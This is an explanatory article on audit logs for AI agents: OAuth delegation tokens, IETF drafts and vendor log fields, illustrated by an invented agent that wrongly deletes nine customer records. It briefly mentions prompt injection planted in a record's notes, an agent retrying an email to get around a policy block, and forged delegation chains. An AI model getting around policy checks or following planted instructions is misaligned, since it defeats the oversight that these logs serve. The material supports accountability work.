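# Audit logs for AI agents: telling the agent's own actions from those a user requested

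## How an agent's action reaches a log, and what an investigator asks of it

An audit log is a record an organisation keeps so that someone can later establish who did what on a computer system, when, and with what authority. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including the accesses and operations of a given period. NIST sets a higher standard for an *audit trail*, which must be sufficient to reconstruct the events that led to an operation, from inception to result. Security teams, accountants and courts use these records after a leak, a disputed payment or a lost file.

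Most of these records rest on the assumption that the account in the log belongs to the person who acted. Few people state this assumption, but NIST once did. According to CSF Tools' *03.03.02* page, NIST told organisations in the previous revision of its Special Publication 800-171 to make sure they could trace each user's actions uniquely to that user, and so hold users accountable.

AI agents undermine that assumption. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps through tools, such as sending an email or deleting a record. It acts at the request of a person, the user, or through that person's account. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent, and the developer is the company that built the model or the product. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, identifies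 one difference from older software in how users give instructions. A click on a button or a completed form is a "clear, auditable grant of intent". An agent may instead receive a typed sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, and has to work out from it what the user wants and how much the user has permitted.

In an invented example, Alice manages customer accounts at a company that gives its staff an AI assistant. At 09:00 she types "clean up duplicate customer records". By 09:07 the agent has deleted 412 records from the customer database, including 9 that were not duplicates. Two days later, one of those nine customers calls about an order, nobody can find her record, and an investigator opens the database's log.

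### From the prompt to the log entry

Alice's sentence goes first to the host, the application in which she typed it. The host combines it with the earlier conversation, with instructions that the developer and the operator wrote in advance, and with a list of tools that the model may use, and sends all of this to the model. The model cannot delete anything. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call: a structured request to another program, with the name of a tool and the arguments for running it. For one of Alice's customers the core of the call might be:

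```json
{ "name": "delete_record", "arguments": { "record_id": "20811" } }
```

Calls take this form under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data that South describes as the most widely adopted. The call does not include Alice's words or any reason for picking record 20811 unless the tool's designer made a field for them.

The host passes the call to a server, which often just wraps the existing programming interface of another service, here the customer database. The server makes its own request to the database with a credential, and the choice of credential depends on whoever built the connection. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not yet fully standardised this last hop, and that developers often relied on custom code for it. The database checks that the credential permits a deletion, deletes the record, writes a line to its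 log and returns a result. That result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), notes that the agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times before it returns a response. In Alice's case, one sentence led to an unknown number of searches and comparisons, followed by at least 412 deletions.

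The evidence is scattered along the path. Alice has her prompt and whatever the assistant displayed to her. The host has the full conversation, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to keep it there, on the principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This protects users, since a tool for booking meeting rooms doesn't need to see a discussion about salaries. But it also means the server in front of the database receives a series of deletions without the request that led to them. MCP has no protocol-level session, so the server cannot connect one call with the next unless the caller supplies something that links them. A caller may attach a trace identifier. It also gives the name of its client program, though the software vendor Zuplo notes in its glossary that this name is self-reported and unverified. The database, at the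 end of the path, has a credential, a time, a network address and an operation.

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), people can observe an agent's harmful behaviour from outside, and the company that hosts the model holds logs of sessions and accounts, but there is no technical way to link the two. A real incident shows the same separation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine.

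### Audit logs and debugging traces

The host is the obvious place to look for the missing request, since it may well have records of each step the agent took. These are often traces, which engineers collect to find faults and to measure speed and cost. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for such traces that is still in development, gives each model call and each tool call its own entry, called a span. A span for a model call must include the type of operation and the provider, and should include details such as the model's name and the amount of text it processed. The prompt, the operator's instructions, the model's output, and the arguments and results of a tool call are all opt-in.

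Leaving the content out by default makes sense because it is bulky and often sensitive, and storing it can be expensive or violate privacy rules. But with default settings, a trace of Alice's morning could contain 412 spans named `execute_tool delete_record`, each with an exact time but without the record number or anything Alice typed. Some of the 412 might also be missing, because the format allows sampling, in which the system keeps only some of the spans. An operator can change these settings. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and keeping a reference to it in the span.

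A trace that captures more content is still not an audit log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases showing what else an auditor needs. In the first, a log records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so the auditor can count the action but not reconstruct it. In the second, an agent sends an email after reading customer records. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those facts, the auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

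Unlike an engineer debugging her own system, an investigator reading an audit log also has to consider whether whoever kept it has edited it. A tamper-evident log lets readers detect later changes, but Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the model's reasoning, and that deployers (called operators here) protect the log against tampering. This is much more than the default trace provides. The MCP specification sets a lower standard. It recommends, but does not require, that client programs log tool usage for audit purposes, so Alice's investigator may find that the host kept no audit log.

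### One deletion under three kinds of credential

That leaves the database's own log, whose content depends heavily on the credential used for the deletion. Here is the log line for record 20811, one of the nine, under three arrangements.

| What the agent logs in with | Line in the database's log |
|---|---|
| Alice's own login | `09:05:12 actor=alice action=delete record=20811 result=ok` |
| A service account that many agents share | `09:05:12 actor=svc-automation action=delete record=20811 result=ok` |
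| An identity of its own, linked to Alice's | `09:05:12 actor=crm-agent-07 for=alice action=delete record=20811 result=ok` |

The first line is the same one Alice would have left by clicking "delete" herself, and nothing in it shows that an agent was involved. This arrangement is called impersonation. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's staff, describes people giving their own credentials to agents as a pattern that has quickly become common and that creates gaps in accountability. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises against it because it makes agent and human actions impossible to distinguish in the log. The speed of the deletions does give Alice's investigator a hint, since 412 in seven minutes is about one a second, too fast for a person working through records one at a time. But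 a bulk-delete button or a script that Alice wrote could produce the same pattern. The company may end up blaming Alice for choices she never saw, and an employee who did delete the records by hand could blame the assistant. The log therefore lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that a person cannot credibly deny an action recorded under their name.

A service account belongs to a program, so the second line shows that software did the deleting, but not which software or for whom. If a dozen agents serve the whole sales department through `svc-automation`, the log doesn't identify Alice, and the investigator has to match times against whatever records the hosts kept. AWS advises against this arrangement too. Giving each type of agent its own name would only partly solve the problem, because two copies of the same assistant can run at once, one for Alice and one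 for a colleague. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends identifiers that distinguish individual running instances.

The third line has a dual identity, with both the agent's name and Alice's. The agent presents its own credential, often a delegation token, that also carries Alice's identity, so the database can record who acted and for whom. NIST, AWS and South all recommend some version of this, which avoids the confusion in the other two lines.

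The log line is much less useful for explaining why record 20811 is gone. It would be identical if Alice had typed "delete record 20811", if the agent had chosen its own rule for what counts as a duplicate, or if the company had configured a standing instruction to remove any customer with no recent orders. It would also be the same if someone had planted a sentence in a customer's notes field telling the agent to delete the record, an attack known as prompt injection. The line doesn't show whether Alice read and approved a list of all 412 records at 09:04, and the 403 correct deletions left lines of the same form as the nine mistakes. The entry `for=alice` records that the agent was working under her authority, but a hurried reader can easily take it to mean that she asked for this deletion.

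### Five questions

The usual lists of what a log should contain do not distinguish these possibilities. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, which sets out a NIST control on the content of audit records, lists six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. The third line above would meet all six if it included a system name and a network address. But a person can be "associated with" a deletion because they requested it, chose it, or only lent the agent an account.

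Research on agents goes further, but still groups different things together. Nian and colleagues have auditors ask who was responsible, and expect the answer to be a chain running from user to agent to skill (a packaged add-on for the agent) to tool to service, possibly with a human approval in between. Such a chain shows the order in which the task was passed along, but may not show at which link the deletion of a real customer became part of the plan. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post from a company that sells identity software, gives a practical reason, which is that intent, authorisation and execution can happen in different places. Booth and colleagues treated the matter as unsettled in February 2026, asking industry how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a verifiable way, and how to bind an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation.

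The investigator has five questions to ask about the nine lost customers, and answering one does not answer the others.

1. Who asked? Someone's request, or some earlier instruction, set the work in motion.
2. Who carried it out? A particular program, and a particular running copy of it, sent the deletion to the database.
3. Who chose this action? The decision to delete record 20811 may have come from Alice, from a rule of the company's, from text that the agent read, or from the agent.
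4. Who authorised it? Somebody's permission covered the deletion, and a person may or may not have agreed to it beforehand.
5. Can the investigator believe the record? Somebody's software wrote it, and somebody may have been able to change it afterwards.

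## Acting as the user or for the user: two identities in one credential

In the log line `actor=crm-agent-07 for=alice`, the database took both names from the credential the agent presented, so the line is only as reliable as the process that issued the credential. For many web services, that process is OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a program use a service with a person's permission but without her password. The program instead presents a token, a small set of data showing whose permission it has and what it may do. An authorization server, often part of a company's login system, issues the token and normally signs it.

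*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another. It defines impersonation and delegation in terms that later proposals for agents have kept.

Impersonation, as when the agent used Alice's login, gives the agent all her rights within some defined context and makes the two indistinguishable there. Other parts of the login system may be able to detect the impersonation, but the standard does not require this. The server can limit an impersonation to an hour or even one use, which reduces the damage an agent can do but does not help identify the agent afterwards.

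Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. The user, Alice, has lent it some of her rights, and everyone who handles the token understands that the agent is acting as her representative. A program acting purely on its own behalf acts neither as the user nor for the user.

### Trading two tokens for one

The exchange starts with the subject token, which identifies the party on whose behalf the request is made. Here that party is Alice, and the assistant's host obtained the token when she signed in. The agent has its own token, the actor token, which identifies the party that will do the work. The host sends both to the authorization server and can add the address of the customer database and a list of the permissions it wants. The request must include the subject token, but the actor token is optional.

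The server checks that each token is valid, applies the company's policy and issues a third token for use at the database. Decoded, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://crm.example.com",
  "exp": 1791194400,
  "scope": "records:read records:delete",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "crm-agent-07"
  }
}
```

The first four fields give the token's issuer, the service that should accept it, its expiry time (10:00 that morning, in seconds since 1970) and its permissions. The `sub` field identifies the subject, Alice. The `act` field identifies the actor, and the `sub` inside it is the agent's name.

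Without the three lines of `act`, this would be an impersonation token. The server would also issue an impersonation token if the host left out the actor token, since Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible with a subject token alone. Even when the host sends both tokens, the server's policy decides whether the new token identifies the agent as well as the user. An investigator who finds only `alice` in the database's log therefore cannot tell whether the agent's host never supplied the agent's name or the company's login system dropped it.

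The server also needs some basis for letting this agent act for Alice at all. The standard offers an optional field for the purpose, `may_act`, which can sit in Alice's subject token:

```json
"may_act": { "sub": "crm-agent-07" }
```

The server can compare this name with the one in the actor token before it issues anything. `may_act` and `act` are easy to confuse in a search through old tokens. `may_act` shows that `crm-agent-07` had clearance to act for Alice, whether or not it ever did, while `act` shows that the server issued a token for it to use. The database may never receive `may_act`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal for describing agents consistently in tokens, would have servers use `may_act` as an input and never copy it into the tokens they issue, so an investigator would have to look for it in the authorization server's records.

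Even a correct `act` field leaves some doubt about who sent the deletions. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for any program that holds a copy. If another program obtained the agent's token, the database would attribute that program's deletions to `crm-agent-07`. The usual remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key, so the sender must prove it holds the key. McGuinness places a reference to that key at the top level of the token, where it applies only to the current actor.

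### Reading a chain of agents

Suppose that the assistant had passed the job to a specialised sub-agent, `dedupe-agent-02`, which compared the records and deleted them. The sub-agent would go through the same exchange, with the token above as its subject token and its own token as the actor token. Leaving out the other fields, the result would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "dedupe-agent-02",
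    "act": {
      "sub": "crm-agent-07"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and each deeper level identifies an earlier one. To follow the task chronologically, the investigator starts with Alice, then reads the `act` entries from the innermost outwards: Alice, `crm-agent-07`, `dedupe-agent-02`. Someone reading from top to bottom would think Alice had dealt with the sub-agent first. If the database's log has room for only one actor, it will probably keep the sub-agent and omit the assistant Alice typed her request to.

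Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decisions on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors "are informational only", and the service must not consider them when deciding whether to allow a deletion.

The history of the task is therefore the least tested part of the token. If the server recorded the wrong name for the current actor, there is a fair chance that some permission check would fail and somebody would look into it. But all 412 deletions would still go through if it recorded the wrong name for the assistant one level down, and the mistake could stay in the logs until an investigator relied on it.

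Implementers are also unsure how much of this history they have to keep. Binula, who was building a server to the standard, asked on the IETF's OAuth mailing list whether it must preserve every earlier actor, including one that appears several times. McGuinness proposes a rule that a server must never drop an earlier actor to shorten the chain, and must refuse the request if the chain exceeds its limit. Without such a rule, someone reading a log couldn't tell whether a two-agent chain was complete or had been cut down from a longer one.

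### The same field can hold different parties

The `sub` field holds the subject of whichever token it appears in, so the agent's own actor token in the exchange above has `"sub": "crm-agent-07"`. If the agent used that token directly for a nightly maintenance job, the database would receive the agent's name in the field that normally holds Alice's. This is correct under the standard, but anyone counting the people in a log's `sub` column would count the agent too. McGuinness describes this as routine and says `sub` can stand for end users, service accounts, AI agents and other programs, with no standard marker to show which.

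Many systems omit `act` and identify the agent by `client_id`, the identifier an application gets when it registers with the authorization server. This works when each registration covers one agent. If the company registered its whole AI assistant product under one `client_id`, Alice's agent and the sub-agent would share it, and the investigator could not tell which of them deleted the record.

The meaning of `act` can also differ between specifications. Transaction tokens carry the identity and context of one request through a company's internal services, and some proposals extend them to agents. In January 2026, the IETF draft *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) used the field `actor` for the agent and `principal` for the person or system that set the agent to work. By April, it used `act` and `sub` instead. A related IETF draft fixes both fields when the transaction starts and records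 later changes of agent in a separate field, `agentic_ctx`. Under that draft, `act` would still identify the assistant when the sub-agent deleted the record, whereas under RFC 8693 it would identify the sub-agent.

For that one deletion, the fields could look like this:

| Arrangement | `sub` | `act` |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation under RFC 8693 | `alice` | `dedupe-agent-02`, with `crm-agent-07` nested inside |
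| Impersonation under RFC 8693 | `alice` | absent |
| The sub-agent's own token, used directly | `dedupe-agent-02` | absent |
| Transaction token with fixed identities | `alice` | `crm-agent-07` |

An investigator who combines logs from several services has to find out which arrangement each one used before comparing them.

### Drafts written for agents

The worked examples in RFC 8693 involve users, administrators and web services. Since 2025, several groups have proposed additions for AI agents in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after at most six months unless someone renews them. None of the drafts described here is a standard.

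When Alice consents to an application's access, she may not be specifying which agent will use that consent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), an IETF draft that expired in February 2026, ties her consent to a particular agent. It adds a field called `requested_actor` to the consent request, and the agent must authenticate with its own actor token before it can collect an access token. The service that the agent is trying to use can start this process, so Alice can be asked when the agent needs access. An investigator would then have a record that she agreed to `crm-agent-07` in particular. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) addresses the same need with existing mechanisms and no new token fields. It identifies an individual instance of the agent's client program, which would help when two copies of an assistant run at once.

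McGuinness concentrates on describing the agent. He would require an `iss` field inside `act`, to show whose naming scheme the agent's name belongs to, since two companies could each have a `crm-agent-07`. He also recommends a field for the type of entity, `sub_profile`:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "sub_profile": "user",
  "act": {
    "sub": "crm-agent-07",
    "iss": "https://login.example.com",
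    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

With the type recorded, an investigator could separate an agent's deletions from those of an ordinary script without looking up each name. But the type is optional, and a service that receives an actor without one must treat its type as unknown. His rule about when `act` can appear may be a more important change. A server would need a basis for adding it, such as a valid actor token, an existing chain from a trusted server, or a recorded consent or policy. A difference between the application's identifier and the user's would not be enough alone.

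*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a gap in nested `act` entries, which show who took part but not what each agent was allowed to do. If the assistant had permission to read, edit and delete records but passed on only the permission to delete, the final token would not show where the permissions had narrowed. The paper proposes a second field, `delegation_chain`, with a record for each handover from one agent to another. Each record contains the two agents' identifiers, the time and the authorization server's signature. It can also include the permissions passed on and a signature by the agent that handed over the task. Permissions can never grow from one step to the next. The server can also pause a handover to ask the user for approval, for example when the receiving agent is new or the operation is risky.

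None of this helps much if the identities are lost when a request leaves the company. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to preserve them. A program exchanges its token for a signed grant at its own organisation's server, then presents the grant to the other organisation's server to get a token that works there.

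| Proposal | Source | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a particular agent | Dissanayaka and Senarath | Expired 26 February 2026 |
| Consent with existing fields | Kumar | Version of 30 August 2026, expires 3 March 2027 |
| Actor profile with entity type | McGuinness | Version of 30 April 2026, expires 1 November 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents | IETF | Version of April 2026, six-month term ends by early November |
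| Signed record of each handover | Liu and colleagues | Version of 6 June 2026, expires 8 December 2026 |
| Identity across organisations | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Version of July 2026, expires 20 January 2027 |

Only the last of these is an IETF OAuth working group document, and it had reached its seventeenth revision. Individuals submitted the others, so a company that builds on one today may find that its old logs follow a convention nobody else adopted.

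### Whether the chain took place

The authorization server signs the whole token, so a service can detect any later change to the names in it. But the earlier agents do not sign their own entries. According to McGuinness, the only signature covering an inner entry is that of the server that issued the current token, and other servers must not treat the entry as independently authenticated.

A debate about the consequences began on the OAuth mailing list in February 2026. Chiradeep (2026) argued that a server following RFC 8693 checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and does not have to check that the two belong to the same piece of work. A compromised program in the middle could use this gap to get a properly signed token for a chain of delegation that never happened. In Alice's case, the names in the token would all be real, but it might show the sub-agent working for her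 when its task had come from a colleague.

Jeff Lombardo, a security architect at AWS, replied in March that RFC 8693 was the wrong place for a fix. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the server cannot know in advance which services and sub-agents it will need, and he doubted that one rule could suit every case. He saw each token exchange as a risk decision for the server. He agreed that the security guidance needed more detail and that a separate draft should standardise chains of actors, but noted that a chain kept for audit also discloses past interactions to whoever receives it. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who co-wrote the consent draft, accepted the criticism but added that an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a specialist nobody could have listed at the start. She was considering a check at each handover, where the server would apply a policy or ask the user before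 issuing a token for the next agent.

Chiradeep thought such checks would work, but that every handover would require another request to the authorization server and an outage there would stop all collaboration between agents. His main real-world example was a 2025 vulnerability at Microsoft. Lombardo pointed out that it came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer's data a token was for, and Chiradeep conceded that the connection was weaker than he had first suggested. By then he wanted the specifications only to describe these attacks and give non-binding guidance for the clearest cases. As far as he knew, no mainstream authorization server checked the integrity of delegation chains.

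That last claim is one participant's impression, and with the Microsoft case set aside, the exchange contains no example of a false chain in use, so it doesn't show that such chains are common. An investigator can still conclude from it that a valid signature on a nested token is weak evidence for the earlier steps, unless the company can show that its server checked how those steps fit together.

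The more ambitious fixes have agents sign records of their own participation. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) has each agent that joins the chain sign a statement naming itself, the user and the service for which it will use the token. Each statement also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which links them in order, and the token carries them all. A dishonest authorization server could then no longer invent an agent's participation, because it would not have the agent's signing key.

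*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) also uses signatures by the agents. According to McGuinness, the design leaves the signatures with the authorization server and puts only a combined fingerprint in the token. This keeps tokens small, but an investigator can verify an agent's signature a year later only if the server has kept it. Some of the design's profiles also let a token disclose only part of the chain, which addresses Lombardo's privacy concern and gives the receiving service less to log.

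Signing has drawbacks that may slow its adoption. A service that relies on these statements needs a trustworthy way to find each agent's public key, and a large company may have many more agents than authorization servers. McGuinness acknowledges that a dishonest server can leave the signatures out, so they protect only services that reject tokens without them. His draft expires on 5 January 2027, and the draft by Krishnan and colleagues expires on 17 December 2026.

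### What a flawless token leaves open

Suppose Alice's company had all of this in place. Alice had consented to `crm-agent-07`, the agent had signed its entry, the token worked only with the agent's key, and the database copied every field into its log. The investigator could then be confident that the authorization server had allowed this agent to delete customer records under Alice's authority until 10:00, and that the agent had used that permission.

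The agent used the same token for all 412 deletions, though, so the token cannot help explain the nine mistakes. The signed statements would not help either, since McGuinness says his design does not cover consent to particular actions. An agent's signature covers which service the agent will call, such as the customer database, but not what the agent will do there.

A narrower token would come closer. Liu and colleagues give an example of one that lets an agent perform a single operation, an inventory check, on a single item. The company could require a new token for every deletion, valid only for that record. But the agent would request the token after it had already picked the record, so the token would show the agent's choice under Alice's name. If the server asked Alice to confirm the deletion and she agreed, there would be evidence that she had approved it, but not that she had requested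 it.

Alice might not have been at work when the record was deleted. Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens when the user is no longer present. An agent running on a schedule could therefore delete records at three in the morning with a valid token that has `alice` in `sub`. The token proves that the agent acted under her authority, but the investigator has to check the host's records to find out whether she asked for record 20811 to be deleted.

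## What current products record about agents and users

Commercial products differ on whose name goes in the user field. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has its own AI agents that can act inside a customer's account. *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains how Datadog's log, Audit Trail, records their actions. The `usr` fields identify a person who acts directly, but when a Datadog agent acts for that person, `usr` identifies the agent and a second set of fields, `delegator`, identifies the person. Another field, `evt.actor.mode`, is `interactive` if a user was present and approved the action, and `autonomous` if a system trigger started the agent with no user involved.

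The log identifies both the agent and the user fairly clearly. But someone who learned to search it before agents were introduced would look for Alice in `usr` and find none of the work she had delegated.

### Finding everything done under Alice's authority

Suppose the customer database logged its events in Datadog's format, and that Alice also corrected six records by hand on the day of the deletions. The log would then hold 412 events with the agent in `usr` and Alice in `delegator`, plus six with Alice in `usr`. To find everything done under her authority, the investigator has to search both fields:

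```
(@usr.id:alice OR @delegator.id:alice)
```

This returns 418 events. To find only what she did by hand, the investigator drops the second half:

```
@usr.id:alice
```

This returns six results. A search on the user field alone therefore misses all 412 deletions, including the nine mistakes, and makes it look as if Alice did little that morning.

Both counts are correct only if every agent fills in the fields. Datadog says its delegation fields cover only the agents and types of action it has already "onboarded", and it publishes a list of what is missing. Its agent Bits SRE fills them in for most actions but not for some tool calls and investigations. Bits Chat fills them in for requests made on the full chat page but not yet for those made in the chat panel inside another page, so the same request from Alice could leave different records depending on where she made it. Bits Agent Builder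 doesn't fill them in at all. Actions by agents from other companies, or by ones the customer built, look the same as any other use of an access key or token.

That last gap can distort both searches. If Alice had connected another company's assistant with her personal access token, any records it changed would presumably appear as her own changes. If it had changed 30 records, the search for her manual work would return 36 events, 30 of them made by the assistant. If the assistant had used a service account's token instead, neither search would return its 30 changes, even if Alice had requested all of them.

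### The same two names in other logs

Microsoft's email log puts the names the other way round. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a scenario in which an agent emailed an outside address. The record in Purview, Microsoft's auditing and compliance service, had the human's address in `UserId` and the agent's identifier in `AgentId`. A search for Alice in `UserId` would return the agent's emails along with her own, so an investigator would have to exclude entries with an `AgentId` to see only what she sent herself. The equivalent search at Datadog would return only her own actions.

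The Purview record had a long identifier for the agent but no readable name, and the network address it listed belonged to Microsoft. Graeber used a token identifier and a request identifier to find the matching entry in a log of calls to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface that had sent the email. That entry had the real network address. He also used the token identifier to find the agent's name, Agent001, in a sign-in log.

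He then had to infer that the agent had been acting for a person, because Microsoft provides no field that states this. He inferred it from two values in the sign-in log, an `agentType` of `agenticAppInstance` and an `agentSubjectType` of `notAgentic`. Here `notAgentic` describes the person the agent was acting for, though a hurried reader could easily think it means that no agent was involved.

Finding the right log can take some work. According to Microsoft, agent sign-ins may appear in any of the four sign-in logs kept by Entra, its identity service. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* says customers' existing monitoring rules and alerts don't recognise the new `agentType` values. A company could therefore have a record of an agent's sign-in and receive no alert about it.

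CloudTrail, the log of calls to Amazon's cloud services, identifies the user but not the agent. In a sample record that AWS published, `userIdentity` contains a developer's role and session, and `invokedBy` contains `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`, the address of the MCP server that AWS runs between agents and its other services. Two different coding assistants using that server would produce the same `invokedBy` value. The fields for the network address and the client program might have distinguished them, but they also contain the server's address.

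CloudTrail includes this value only for calls that go through a server AWS manages, and only if the customer has turned on data event logging. A customer that runs its own MCP server has to change the server's code to tag each session. The tags then appear in the log entry for the start of the session, and the investigator has to match session names to connect them to later actions. An agent can also bypass MCP by running a shell command with the developer's credentials, and AWS acknowledges that nothing marks such a command as the agent's. A CloudTrail entry with no sign of an agent is therefore weak evidence that a person acted.

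Agents that a company hosts on AWS often run under their own role, so the logs can omit the user who requested an action. Teleport, which sells a product to fix this, notes that when such an agent calls a tool on AWS Lambda, CloudTrail shows the tool's role but not the person who triggered the action.

Google's products differ in which identity they record for an agent's actions. Gemini Cloud Assist helps customers manage their cloud systems. When a user asks for a change in the chat panel, Google Cloud records it under the user's identity, "as if you took the action". For background tasks, such as investigating an alert, the assistant uses a service account. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* covers agents that customers build and host with Google. If the customer has enabled logging, the logs show both the user's and the agent's identities when the agent acts for a user,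 and only the agent's when it acts on its own authority. An investigator who finds only a user's name in a Google log therefore needs to know which product made the change.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has an agent called Copilot that writes code and proposes changes. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields `actor_is_agent`, which is always true for events by agents, and `user`, which identifies the person who initiated the event. A search for `actor:Copilot` finds the agent's activity.

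The table compares these logs. A dash means that the vendor's guide to the log describes no such field.

| Log | User | Agent | Link to the prompt | Approval | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog Audit Trail | `delegator` if an agent acted, otherwise `usr` | `usr` | – | Implied by `interactive` mode | Outside agents, and some actions by Datadog's own |
| Microsoft Entrabot | – | `agent_id` | – | – | `agent_id` becomes "unknown" if the lookup fails |
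| Microsoft Purview | `UserId` | `AgentId` | Message identifiers for Copilot chats | Consent to access only, in Entra's log | Some channels in Copilot Studio |
| AWS CloudTrail | `userIdentity` | – (`invokedBy` shows the MCP server) | – (tool call and session identifier only) | Consent to access only | Agents that bypass AWS's managed MCP servers |
| Gemini Cloud Assist, in chat | User's identity | – | – | Required, but no field described | No entry if that log type is off |
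| Google Agent Runtime | User's identity | Agent's identity | – | – | No entries unless the customer enables logging |
| GitHub audit log | `user` | `actor_is_agent` | `agent_session_id` | – | Prompts sent from a user's own machine |

### Prompts and approvals

GitHub comes closest to connecting an action with the request behind it. Events from an agent's session have an `agent_session_id`. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit (a saved set of changes) by its cloud-based coding agent would also contain a permanent link to the full session logs. If the customer database recorded similar links, the investigator could go straight from the deletion of record 20811 to Alice's conversation with the assistant.

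The link helps only with sessions that GitHub has recorded. GitHub says its audit log keeps events for 180 days and leaves out the prompts a user sends to Copilot locally. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a way for companies to collect prompts, responses and tool calls, including those from several code editors. The preview is limited to certain kinds of enterprise account, and an administrator has to switch it on. Each record has a user identifier and a request identifier, but GitHub's list of fields does not include `agent_session_id`, so matching these records to the audit log may take extra work.

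Other vendors separate the prompt from the audit record. Microsoft's Purview record of a conversation with its Copilot assistant contains identifiers for the prompt and the response, but not their text. An investigator with the right permissions can see the text in another Purview tool. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* says Google replaces the text with `<elided>` unless the customer has turned on prompt logging, but always logs the agent's identifier. A sample entry from AWS shows that CloudTrail can record exactly what the agent sent to AWS's MCP server and what it got back. CloudTrail has no copy of what the user typed, which stays with the host under MCP.

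Because these defaults don't keep prompts, somebody has to turn on the setting before an incident. An investigator who turns it on two days later won't recover what Alice typed.

For each file or message that Copilot used, the Purview record includes a field called `XPIADetected`, which shows whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection there. If the deleted customer's notes had contained an instruction planted by an outsider, a flag like this could direct the investigator to it. The flag would not prove that the agent had followed the instruction, and the detector could miss an injection entirely.

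These products record less about whether the user approved an action. Datadog's `interactive` value implies approval, but Datadog describes no field for what the user saw or when she agreed. Google Cloud requires explicit consent for every change that Cloud Assist makes from a chat, then records the change as though the user had made it directly. A deletion that Alice approved in the chat would therefore look the same as one she made herself.

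Microsoft and AWS record a user's consent to access, but not to particular actions. In Graeber's scenario, the user's consent appeared in a separate Entra log about 21 minutes before the email went out. It covered a blueprint, a template that several agents can share, and did not mention the email. The equivalent AWS event, `AuthorizeOAuth2Access`, records that a user authorised a client program to connect.

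### Labels based on the credential

Some products go further than naming the parties and attach a label that seems to answer the question of who was responsible. One is Entrabot, an agent that can have its own user account in Microsoft's systems, send Teams messages and work with files. Microsoft's *Audit*, a page of its documentation, describes a field called `attribution_type` with three values:

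- `agent` means that the action used the agent's own identity.
- `delegated-human` means that the action used a token the human had delegated.
- `none` means that the identity was unknown or unauthenticated.

These definitions are clear, but all three concern the credential, so the labels don't show who decided on an action. Suppose Alice types "delete record 20811" and Entrabot deletes it under its own identity. The label is `agent`, although Alice picked the record. Now suppose she types "clean up duplicate customer records", and Entrabot wrongly decides that 20811 is a duplicate and deletes it with her token. The label is `delegated-human`, although she had never heard of the record.

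The choice of credential often doesn't depend on the task. An engineer may have set up the agent to use the user's token for every request. If the company then switched Entrabot to its own identity, the proportion of actions labelled `agent` would rise sharply, even if users made the same requests and the model made the same choices. A manager who saw this increase might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more independent.

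Entrabot's code could also mislabel entries. The program that writes an entry supplies the label, which defaults to `agent`. Microsoft also gives the language model a tool for recording its own steps, but that tool has no parameter for the label, so its entries would presumably be labeled `agent` even when the action used Alice's token. The format also has no dedicated field for the human's name, so `delegated-human` does not identify anyone unless the program adds a name to the free-form `metadata` field.

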